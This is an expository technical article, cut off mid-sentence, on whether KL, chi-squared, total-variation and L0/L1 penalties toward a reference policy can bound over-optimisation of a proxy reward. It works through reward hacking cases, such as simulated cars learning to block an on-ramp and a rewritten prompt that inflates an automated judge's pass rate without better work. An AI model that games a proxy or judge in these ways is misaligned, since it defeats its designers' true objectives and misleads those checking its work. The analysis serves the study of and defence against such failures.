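# Can Penalties for Departing from a Reference Bound the Over-Optimisation of a Proxy Objective?

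## Proxy objectives, reference behaviour and penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the actions available in each situation.

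Designers usually can't measure the true objective, which is what they want the system to achieve, while training runs. For example, they may not be able to measure whether commuters get home sooner or whether an answer helped. So they train on a proxy objective (or proxy reward), a score they can measure and that seems to go along with what they want. The proxy error of an output or a state is its proxy score minus its true score. Training searches for high proxy scores, and a large positive error can produce one. To keep the search away from such errors, designers commonly add a second term to the objective, which penalises the system for departing from behaviour they already trust. Whether the penalty works depends on what kinds of errors the proxy has and on how the penalty measures the departure.

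### Fast traffic and late commuters

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to drive autonomous cars in simulated highway traffic. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. In one task, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy straight road. The true objective is mainly to keep everyone's commute short. The proxy replaces commuting time with average speed, which seems harmless because faster traffic normally means shorter trips.

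Small neural networks trained on this proxy learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Average speed then rises because the cars on the main road, which far outnumber those on the ramp, don't have to brake for merging cars. Average commuting time also rises because the stopped cars never reach their destinations.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran the same kind of task in *Correlated Proxies*, with the true reward set to minus the total commuting time. A policy that imitates human drivers scored about −2,280, while one trained on average speed alone scored about −57,380, some twenty-five times worse. Training directly on commuting time gave about −930, so it was possible to improve on human driving, but training on the proxy produced a much worse result.

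Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true objective. Over-optimisation is the process that leads to it, in which further optimisation raises the proxy score while the true score falls, often after both have risen for a while. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly at its own task on new examples, whereas an over-optimised model gets better at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true objective. Not every flawed proxy lowers the true reward. Pan and colleagues built nine, across traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and five led to a drop in true reward.

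Whether average speed was a bad proxy from the start depends on how the cars are driven. Laidlaw and colleagues found that it correlates with the true reward under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation with their own networks driving and found that it was negative in the on-ramp task.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the popular form does not distinguish.

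- **Regressional.** If the proxy is the true score plus random noise, then choosing a high proxy score also means choosing high noise. Where true scores and noise have the same bell-shaped spread around zero, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2. No inexact measure escapes this, though in the simple model the top scorer is still the best bet.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge misreads winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
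- **Causal.** Someone raises the measure by a route that doesn't pass through the goal. A teacher who alters the grades adds nothing to what the pupils know.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own aims games the measure. The stock example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The four kinds of error often occur together. The blocked on-ramp looks extremal because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the problem doesn't show up in ordinary traffic. It is also causal, because stopping the car raises average speed without helping anyone through the junction. A penalty for departing from familiar behaviour is most obviously useful against extremal error, but regressional error is also present within familiar behaviour.

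In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the proxy error's distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

A simple formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps show why a good proxy can still fail. It defines the proxy reward as $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the true acceptability of an output, $s$ is a spurious feature that raters rewarded, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting $q$ gives a proxy error of $(1-\alpha)(s-q)$. Even at $\alpha = 0.9$, the proxy reward rises whenever a search raises $s$ by more than nine points for each point of $q$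 it gives up. That trade may never be possible among ordinary outputs, but a strong optimiser searches well beyond them.

### Charging for distance from a reference

The reference policy is the trusted starting behaviour. In the traffic task it is the imitation of human driving. For a chatbot it is usually the model after it has learned to follow instructions but before reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues require only that humans have checked the trusted policy and found it acceptable, so it doesn't have to be good. For the on-ramp task they used a tiny network with four hidden units.

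Write $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $D$ for some measure of its distance from the reference policy. The penalised objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi,\tilde R) \;-\; \lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is the amount subtracted from the proxy score for each unit of distance from the reference. When $\lambda$ is zero, the system optimises the proxy alone, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, the best policy returns to the reference. Lambert gives the same formula for language models, where most implementations as of 2026 use KL divergence as the distance.

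Under a hard limit, the system instead maximises $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ subject to $D(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le d$. Departures within the limit are not penalised, and those beyond it are ruled out regardless of the gain in proxy reward. A penalty applies to every departure but allows any of them if the gain is large enough. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and an exploit lies 3 units from the reference. The penalty is 6, so a system that gains 10 points of proxy reward from the exploit will adopt it. A hard limit of 1 unit would exclude the exploit however large the gain.

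Still, a penalty does imply a limit of sorts. The reference policy pays no charge, so a policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective must satisfy

$$D(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\lambda}.$$

If no policy can beat the reference by more than $B$ points of proxy reward, the distance stays below $B/\lambda$. If the proxy reward is unbounded, the distance has no guaranteed bound. Hard limits avoid this problem, but somebody has to know where to set them. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar complaint about constrained reinforcement learning in general, which they say moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

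### Ways to measure a change

The simplest measures compare two lists of numbers. Suppose three numbers change by 3, 0 and −4.

- The L0 penalty counts the components that changed: 2.
- The L1 penalty adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 penalty adds up the squared changes: 9 + 16 = 25. (Many authors take the square root, which gives 5.)

The L0 count jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and then stays flat, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A soft L0 penalty is a smooth substitute for the count.

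Other measures compare probability distributions. For example, a car might choose between merging and stopping, where $p$ is the new policy's probability of an action and $q$ is the reference policy's. The reference policy stops 10% of the time in the first numerical column of the table and 0.1% of the time in the second. The new policy stops half the time in both.

| Measure | Formula | Stopping goes from 10% to 50% | Stopping goes from 0.1% to 50% |
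|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | $\sum \lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Total variation distance | $\tfrac12\sum \lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.499 |
| KL divergence | $\sum p\,\ln(p/q)$ | 0.51 | 2.76 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum p\,(p/q) - 1$ | 1.78 | 249 |

Total variation distance is the largest amount by which the two policies can disagree about the probability of any event, so it never exceeds 1. It barely distinguishes a policy that does more of what the reference did often from one that does more of what the reference did rarely. KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are more sensitive to this difference because they use the ratio $p/q$ of the new policy's probability to the reference's. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Both rise when the new policy often does what the reference did rarely,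 but chi-squared rises far more steeply. Both are infinite if the new policy does something that the reference never does.

KL divergence is not strictly a distance, as Lambert notes, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". One reason is that it depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the first case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

### Where to take the measurement

The same formula can measure quite different things depending on what it compares. It is usually applied to the policies' output probabilities, to measure how differently the new policy chooses in each situation that comes up. This is easy to compute, but it can miss a lot when the effects of small choices accumulate. Suppose a reference car never stops permanently, while a new car does so with probability 1% in each second. The total variation distance between their choices in any one second is only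 0.01, but after five minutes the new car is stuck with probability 95%.

The alternative is to compare where the two policies end up. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later moments less weight, and the factor in front makes the frequencies add up to 1. A policy's average reward is then the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by their frequencies, $J(\pi,R)=\sum \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy, so two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure earn nearly the same true reward, unless that reward is enormous somewhere they differ. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to a single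 prompt, nothing comes afterwards, so the two ways of measuring coincide.

There is some direct evidence that output probabilities can be a poor signal. Pan and colleagues used distance from the trusted policy to detect policies that had gone wrong, rather than as a penalty. For the proxy that replaces commuting time with average speed, they averaged the Hellinger distance between action probabilities over each drive. This measure ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the range of the distance over the drive instead of its mean raised this to 71.4%. The test included only 23 policies, 7 of them bad, so neither figure is very precise.

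A third option is to measure the departure inside the system, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). L0, L1 and L2 penalties apply directly to these. But the size of a change in the weights doesn't determine how much behaviour changes. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, together with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same.

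### Three meanings of "bounded"

People who claim that a penalty bounds the damage may have any of three promises in mind.

One possible guarantee is that the true score never falls below the reference's, $J(\pi,R) \ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)$. Laidlaw and colleagues use this condition to define reward hacking, which occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the reference's.

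Another is that the gap between proxy score and true score stays under a known number. In the most demanding version, the proxy error is at most $c$, in either direction, for every state and action. A penalty would then hardly be needed, because the policy with the best proxy score would come within $2c$ of the best possible true score. The proxy can overstate that policy's true score by at most $c$ and understate the best policy's by at most $c$. But Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the error can be arbitrarily large in some states. On the ramp, for example, a stopped car's commute grows for as long as it waits. At best, a penalty can keep the policy where the error is small.

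The last is that the probability of a bad outcome stays small. A bound on total variation distance gives this with almost no further argument. If the reference crashes in 0.1% of drives, and the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole drives is 0.01, the new policy crashes in at most 1.1% of drives. The distance has to be measured over whole drives, because a distance of 0.01 for each separate second gives a much weaker guarantee.

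A penalty may provide one of these guarantees without the others. Suppose the reference scores 10 on both proxy and true reward. A new policy with a proxy score of 1,000 and a true score of 11 meets the first guarantee, but the gap between its scores is 989. A policy with a proxy score of 12 and a true score of 8 has a gap of only 4 but is worse than the reference. A policy with a true score of 12 in 99% of runs and −100 in the rest averages 10.88, which is better than the reference, but one run in a hundred is a disaster. A disaster with a probability of one in 100,000 may be acceptable to someone who worries only about probabilities, but if it lowers the true score by ten million points, it lowers the average by 100.

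In the traffic simulator, the best penalised policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained scored about −1,150, against −2,280 for the human-like reference. This result easily meets the first promise, but they chose the penalty coefficient using the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. The score is also an average over whole simulations, so a few drivers could still have waited a long time on the ramp.

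## Which proxy errors each distance can bound

Write $e(y)$ for the proxy error of an output $y$. A policy's average error, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$, is the gap between its average proxy score and its average true score. The reference policy usually has a gap of its own, because the proxy also misjudges ordinary behaviour. Training adds the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e] \;=\; \sum_y \big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)\,e(y).$$

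Each term multiplies the change in an output's probability by the proxy's error on that output. A distance from the reference measures only how much the probabilities change. Bounding $\Delta$ also requires a limit on the errors, and each distance requires a different kind of limit.

An upper bound on $\Delta$ gives a lower bound on the gain in true score, which equals the gain in proxy score minus $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is at most 3 and the proxy score rises by 5, the true score rises by at least 2. If the proxy score rises by only 2, the true score may fall by as much as 1.

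An error that is the same for every output adds nothing to $\Delta$. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a proxy that overrates every output by the same constant. Even if the constant is large, the proxy ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so optimising it does no harm.

A greater distance doesn't always mean a larger gap, either. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference policy gives each of three outputs a probability of 1/3, and the proxy overrates the second output by 1, so the reference policy's gap is 0.33. A policy with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the reference (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural), but its gap is only 0.15. A policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away, but its gap is 0.40. So the inequalities below only give upper bounds on the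 gap.

### Matching each distance with a measure of error

**Total variation distance** goes with the range of the error, $M$, which is the largest error minus the smallest:

$$|\Delta| \;\le\; M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The bound holds because some outputs can gain probability only if others lose it, and the total variation distance is the amount moved. At worst, all of it moves from the most underrated output to the most overrated one, which adds $M$ for each unit of probability. In terms of the L1 distance, the same bound has $M/2$ in place of $M$.

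Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a version of this inequality with twice the largest absolute error in place of the range. He also points out that most reward models (networks that learn to predict human ratings) end in a layer whose output can be any number. Unless the designer clips the score or knows of some other limit on it, $M$ may be infinite.

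**Chi-squared divergence** goes with the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}(e)$. Let $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the probability ratio and $\bar e$ the average error under the reference. Then $\Delta$ is the reference average of $(w-1)(e-\bar e)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the product into two factors:

$$|\Delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\cdot\;\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}(e).$$

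Here the error on a single output can be arbitrarily large, as long as the reference produces that output rarely enough to keep the error's standard deviation small.

**KL divergence** needs a stronger assumption. The tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function $h$ of the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\exp(h)].$$

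Setting $h = t(e-\bar e)$ for a positive number $t$, and dividing by $t$, gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(t(e-\bar e)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The expectation on the right is the exponential moment of the error. The bound holds for every positive $t$, so we can choose the $t$ that gives the lowest bound. Because of the exponential, a single very large error can dominate the average even if it is very rare under the reference. If the error is heavy-tailed, the exponential moment is infinite for every positive $t$ and the inequality gives no bound. A later section discusses this case.

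Mroueh applies the inequality to rewards, but the proof works equally well for errors. If the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its exponential moment is no larger than that of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $t$ gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

For somewhat fatter tails, called sub-gamma, he adds a term proportional to the KL divergence itself. An error with range $M$ is always sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = M/2$, so the bound becomes $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Wahi derives the same formula from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

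**A cap on the probability ratio** goes with the average absolute size of the error under the reference. Suppose the new policy makes no output more than $C$ times as likely as the reference did. Then its average absolute error is at most $C$ times the reference's. For $C$ of at least 2, the growth of the gap satisfies

$$|\Delta| \;\le\; (C-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|e|.$$

This assumption about the error is the weakest of the four, since the error's average absolute size can be finite when its standard deviation isn't. The condition on the policy is correspondingly strict, because it must hold for every output separately. Quantilizers, covered in a later section, rely on a cap of this kind.

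All of these inequalities also hold for states and actions, with occupancy measures in place of output probabilities.

### One exploit, checked against each bound

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit with probability 0.0001. The proxy overrates the exploit by 100 points and scores everything else correctly. The trained policy produces the exploit with probability 0.01, and the probabilities of all other outputs fall proportionally.

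The average error rises from $0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$ under the reference to $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ under the new policy, an increase of 0.99.

| Distance from the reference | Matching measure of error | Bound on the gap's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation: 0.0099 | Range: 100 | $100 \times 0.0099 = 0.99$ |
| Chi-squared: 0.980 | Standard deviation: 1.000 | $\sqrt{0.980} \times 1.000 = 0.99$ |
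| KL: 0.0362 nats | Log of exponential moment at $t = 0.0462$: 0.0095 | $(0.0362 + 0.0095)/0.0462 = 0.99$ |
| Largest probability ratio: 100 | Mean absolute error: 0.01 | $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$ |

All four bounds are exact here because the example is the worst case for each. The proxy is wrong on only one output, and the policy differs from the reference only in making that output more likely.

The convenient forms of the KL bound are much looser. Pinsker's inequality gives $100 \times \sqrt{0.0362/2} \approx 13.5$. The sub-Gaussian formula gives 6.3 with the smallest $\sigma$ that works for this error, which is about 23.

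The ordinary standard deviation can be used in a bound with chi-squared divergence, but not with KL divergence. Here it is 1, and putting it into the sub-Gaussian formula gives 0.27, which isn't a bound because the actual growth is larger.

The two can get much further apart if the exploit is rarer and worse. Suppose its reference probability is one in a hundred million and its error is 10,000 points, so that the standard deviation is still 1. With the same KL divergence of 0.036 nats, a policy can use the exploit about 0.31% of the time, and the gap grows by about 31 instead of 0.99. The chi-squared divergence rises from 0.98 to about 970. A designer who watched only the KL divergence and the standard deviation would see no difference between the two cases.

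A small KL divergence can also be falsely reassuring. A policy that raises an ordinary habit from 50% of its answers to 63% moves about 0.036 nats from the reference, roughly as far as the policy that made the original exploit a hundred times more common.

Most real policies change many things at once, which makes the bounds looser. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a convenient test because its distances have known limits. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If the original exploit has the highest possible score, best-of-100 returns it whenever it is among the 100 draws, which happens 0.995% of the time. The gap grows by 0.985, almost the same amount as before.

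But best-of-100 also favours every other high-scoring answer, and these harmless changes add to the distance. Under Mroueh's formulas, the total variation distance can reach 0.945, the KL divergence 3.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence 49. These values bound the growth by about 94 for total variation, about 47 for KL and about 7 for chi-squared. The probability ratio gives a much tighter bound, still 0.99, because an answer can win only if it is among the hundred draws and so becomes at most a hundred times as likely.

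However, the looseness depends on the error, and for some errors the chi-squared bound is close to what actually happens. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports that the regret of best-of-$n$, its shortfall in true reward compared with a better policy, can grow as fast as $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error. The chi-squared bound grows at the same rate, because the chi-squared divergence of best-of-$n$ is at most about $n/2$.

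### Why a count of changed outputs gives no bound

An L0 penalty on the output distribution counts the outputs whose probability changed. The exploit example shows why this count can't bound the gap on its own. If the exploit's extra 0.0099 of probability all comes from one common answer, the count is 2. In the original version, every other output loses a little probability, so the count is the total number of outputs the system can produce, perhaps many millions. The gap grows by 0.99 in both cases.

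The count is still 2 if the policy moves much more probability. If the reference gives one safe answer 95% of the time, the new policy can move 90 percentage points from that answer to the exploit. The gap then grows by 90 points if the proxy overrates the exploit by 100 points, and by 900,000 if it overrates it by a million.

To turn the count into a bound, one has to limit both the size of the errors and the probability that moves. If at most $k$ outputs change, each by at most $\delta$, then the L1 distance is at most $k\delta$ and

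$$|\Delta| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,k\,\delta\,M.$$

But the bound now comes from the L1 distance, and $k$ is useful only for limiting that distance. With $k = 2$ and $\delta = 0.0099$, the formula again gives 0.99.

Wahi raises a related problem about prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. Developers often limit how many edits an automatic optimiser may make to a prompt, which resembles a penalty for departing from the original. An edit count alone doesn't justify any of the inequalities above, because one added line can change behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may do almost nothing. Wahi describes a production system in which a new prompt that used an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised one of the judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, didn't change.

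### A penalty as a game against an adversary

The bounds so far start with a given error and limit the harm it can do at a given distance. One can also start with the penalty and work out which errors it already protects against. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) does this for a very broad class of penalties.

Their argument rests on convexity. A penalty is convex if its value for a mixture of two behaviours is never more than the same mixture of its values for each. KL and chi-squared divergence are both convex. At any point, a convex curve is as high as the highest straight line that lies on or below the curve. The same holds for a convex penalty on occupancy measures, where each "line" is a sum of the frequencies of states and actions with fixed weights. An average reward has the same form, so subtracting the penalty is equivalent to letting an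 imaginary adversary pick the most damaging adjustment to the reward, with an amount that depends on the adjustment added back.

In the notation used here, with $\hat R$ for the proxy reward, their result is

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda D(\pi)\Big] \;=\; \min_{R'}\Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi,R') + \lambda D^{*}\Big(\frac{\hat R-R'}{\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

The adversary chooses an altered reward $R'$ to minimise the best attainable score plus a term $\lambda D^*$ that penalises departures from the proxy. The function $D^*$ is the convex conjugate of $D$, so the choice of $D$ determines it. Husain and colleagues also prove that the policy that maximises the penalised objective is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward without any penalty.

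Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a set of permitted alterations. Maximising the penalised reward is then the same as maximising the worst case over that set:

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda D(\pi)\Big] \;=\; \max_{\pi}\;\min_{R'\in\mathcal{R}}\; J(\pi,R').$$

For a KL penalty, the adversary may subtract $\Delta r = \hat R - R'$ from the proxy as long as, in every situation,

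$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\Delta r/\lambda)\big] \;\le\; 1.$$

This is the same exponential moment as before, with $t = 1/\lambda$. If $\Delta r$ satisfies the condition, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality implies that its average under any policy $\pi$ is at most $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The objective already subtracts this amount as a penalty, which is therefore at least as large as the average of any error in the set.

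Under this condition, the adversary can't lower the reward for one action without raising it for another, because an average of exponentials exceeds 1 if some exponents are positive and none are negative. The most damaging permitted alteration subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each action's reward. In the exploit example with $\lambda = 20$, it subtracts $20\ln 100 \approx 92$ points from the exploit's reward and adds about 0.2 points to the reward for everything else. The new policy's average reward falls by 0.72 points, the same as the KL penalty.

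Brekelmans and colleagues calculated these alterations for an agent in a small grid world, which earns 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the worst-case alteration lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. An agent trained with a weak penalty hardly ever deviates from its preferred route and can withstand only small alterations. An agent trained with a strong penalty can withstand larger ones, but the value of its penalised objective is lower, so it is guaranteed less reward.

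### What the guarantee covers

If the true reward is in the set, every policy's average true score is at least as high as its penalised proxy score, whether or not training has found the best policy. The bound is on the average, so a rare disaster can still occur. It also doesn't guarantee that a policy will do at least as well as the reference. A permitted error can't have a positive average under the reference, so the reference's proxy score may be lower than its true score. A new policy that beats the reference's proxy score may still fall short of the reference's true score by that difference.

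If the true reward is outside the set, the inequality may not hold, and a designer who relies on it may be badly misled. Suppose every output in the exploit example has a true score of 0, while the proxy gives the exploit 100 and everything else 0. The proxy overrates one output and underrates none, so the true reward is outside the set for every value of $\lambda$.

Mroueh gives the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(\hat R/\lambda)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. It yields these figures:

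| Penalty coefficient $\lambda$ | How often the best policy uses the exploit | Penalised score, read as a floor on the true score | Actual true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 10 | 69% | 11.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 53.9 | 0 |

The false floor is negligible at $\lambda = 20$ and very large at $\lambda = 5$. Subtracting a constant from the proxy would repair the guarantee without changing which policy is best. But the constant has to be as large as the false floor, and calculating it requires the size and reference probability of the error, which the designer doesn't know.

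The guarantee also covers only mistakes in the reward. Brekelmans and colleagues note that Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) use a separate penalty on the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward, to handle changes in how the environment responds to actions.

### Choosing the errors before the penalty

The theorem's generality is also a reason to object to it. Husain and colleagues prove it for any concave objective that meets a mild continuity condition, and subtracting a convex penalty from an ordinary reward always gives a concave objective. Nearly any penalty is therefore the right one for some robust problem, so calling a penalty "robust" is no reason to prefer it to another.

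For example, a designer might penalise a chatbot by $\lambda$ times the square of the average number of exclamation marks in its answers. This penalty is convex, so it also has an adversary, which may deduct $s$ points per exclamation mark if it adds back $s^2/4\lambda$ points. The chatbot is provably robust to a proxy that overrates exclamation marks, and the proof is as valid as the one for KL divergence. But this robustness is useful only if the raters behind the proxy like exclamation marks too much, and convex duality can't show whether they do.

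The objection seems right, but the theorem is still useful because it translates a penalty into a checkable claim about errors. Using a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ amounts to claiming that the exponential moment of the error at $1/\lambda$ is small. If there is no reason to believe this, the penalty may still help, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

One can also choose a set of plausible errors first and derive the penalty from it, as Derman and colleagues do using the set's convex conjugate. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman's set for the KL penalty is smaller and has a different shape, but its worst case leads to the same penalised objective. The same penalty can therefore come with different guarantees, depending on how one describes the errors.

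*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward, and optimises the policy for the worst case. It rescales the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and uses a chi-squared divergence. This divergence suits the assumption because the bound it gives depends on the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference policy, which can be calculated from the correlation. If both rewards have this scale and their correlation under the reference policy is $r$, the standard deviation of the error is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, or about 0.45 when $r = 0.9$. Laidlaw and colleagues base their own theorem on the same assumption, and the section on chi-squared penalties returns to it.

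Someone still has to estimate the correlation or the standard deviation from data. The natural method is to sample outputs from the reference policy and have experts compare the proxy's scores with their own careful judgements. A sample of 1,000 outputs would miss the exploit from the worked example about 90% of the time. When it did, the estimated standard deviation would be 0 instead of 1, so the chi-squared bound would imply that the gap couldn't grow at all.

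## How L1, L0 and soft L0 penalties price a departure

The bounds in the previous section limit the harm a system can do at a given distance from its reference, but they don't determine how far it goes. The system keeps moving as long as another step adds more to the proxy reward than to the penalty, and L1, L0 and L2 penalties increase by very different amounts for the same step.

Suppose the reference behaviour consists of several numerical settings, such as a car's cruising speed and the gap it leaves to the car in front. Let $d_j$ be the amount by which the new system changes setting $j$. The penalised objective is

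$$\max_d \; G(d) - \lambda\sum_j P(d_j),$$

where $G(d)$ is the gain in proxy reward over the reference and $P$ is the price of a change. The L1 price is $|d|$, and the L0 price is 1 for any change at all. For L2, half the squared change, $\tfrac12 d^2$, is convenient because its slope is simply $d$.

### What each penalty does to a single change

Suppose the proxy score peaks when one setting changes by $a$. Near a smooth peak the score falls off roughly as a parabola, so let the shortfall in proxy reward after a change of $d$ be $\tfrac12(d-a)^2$. The system then minimises $\tfrac12(d-a)^2+\lambda P(d)$, where $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight.

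With the L1 price and a positive $d$, the slope of this sum is $d-a+\lambda$, which is zero at $d=a-\lambda$. If $a$ is positive but smaller than $\lambda$, that point is negative, and the best choice is to stay at zero. Negative values of $a$ work the same way, so

$$d^* = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\,0).$$

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. It shrinks every change by the same amount and removes the small ones.

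The L0 penalty is $\lambda$ for a change of any size, so a system that changes the setting at all does best to change it by the full $a$. Leaving the setting unchanged loses $\tfrac12 a^2$ of proxy reward. The system therefore makes the full change if $|a|>\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and otherwise makes none, a rule called hard-thresholding. The half-squared penalty gives $d^*=a/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks every change but never to zero.

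With $\lambda=1$, the three rules give these results:

| Change the proxy favours | L1 | L0 | Half-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, point out that L0 doesn't shrink the values it keeps, whereas L1 and L2 do. This suited their aim of removing unneeded weights from a network, because it helps if the remaining weights keep their full size. A safety penalty has nearly the opposite purpose. The largest departures are usually the ones a designer most wants to restrain, and L0 doesn't shrink them.

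### Soft L0: gates and saturating prices

Louizos and colleagues attach a random gate to each weight and penalise the probability that the gate is open, which gives gradient descent a gradient to follow. Their penalty measures departure from zero. To measure departure from a reference instead, one can write each setting as its reference value plus $\delta_j z_j$, where $\delta_j$ is a proposed change and $z_j$ is a gate that cancels the change at 0 and applies it in full at 1.

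Each gate follows what they call a hard-concrete distribution. Sampling one takes four steps:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s=\mathrm{Sigmoid}\big((\ln u-\ln(1-u)+\ln\alpha)/\beta\big)$. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\ln\alpha$, which makes the gate more or less likely to open, while $\beta$ is a fixed "temperature" that controls how strongly the values cluster near the two ends.
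3. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, $\bar s=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, for example with $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$.
4. Clip it, so that anything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

With $\ln\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1. Without the stretching and clipping, the gate would get close to zero but never reach it, so no change would disappear completely.

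The probability that a gate isn't zero has an exact formula, so training doesn't have to estimate the penalty by sampling. The expected count is

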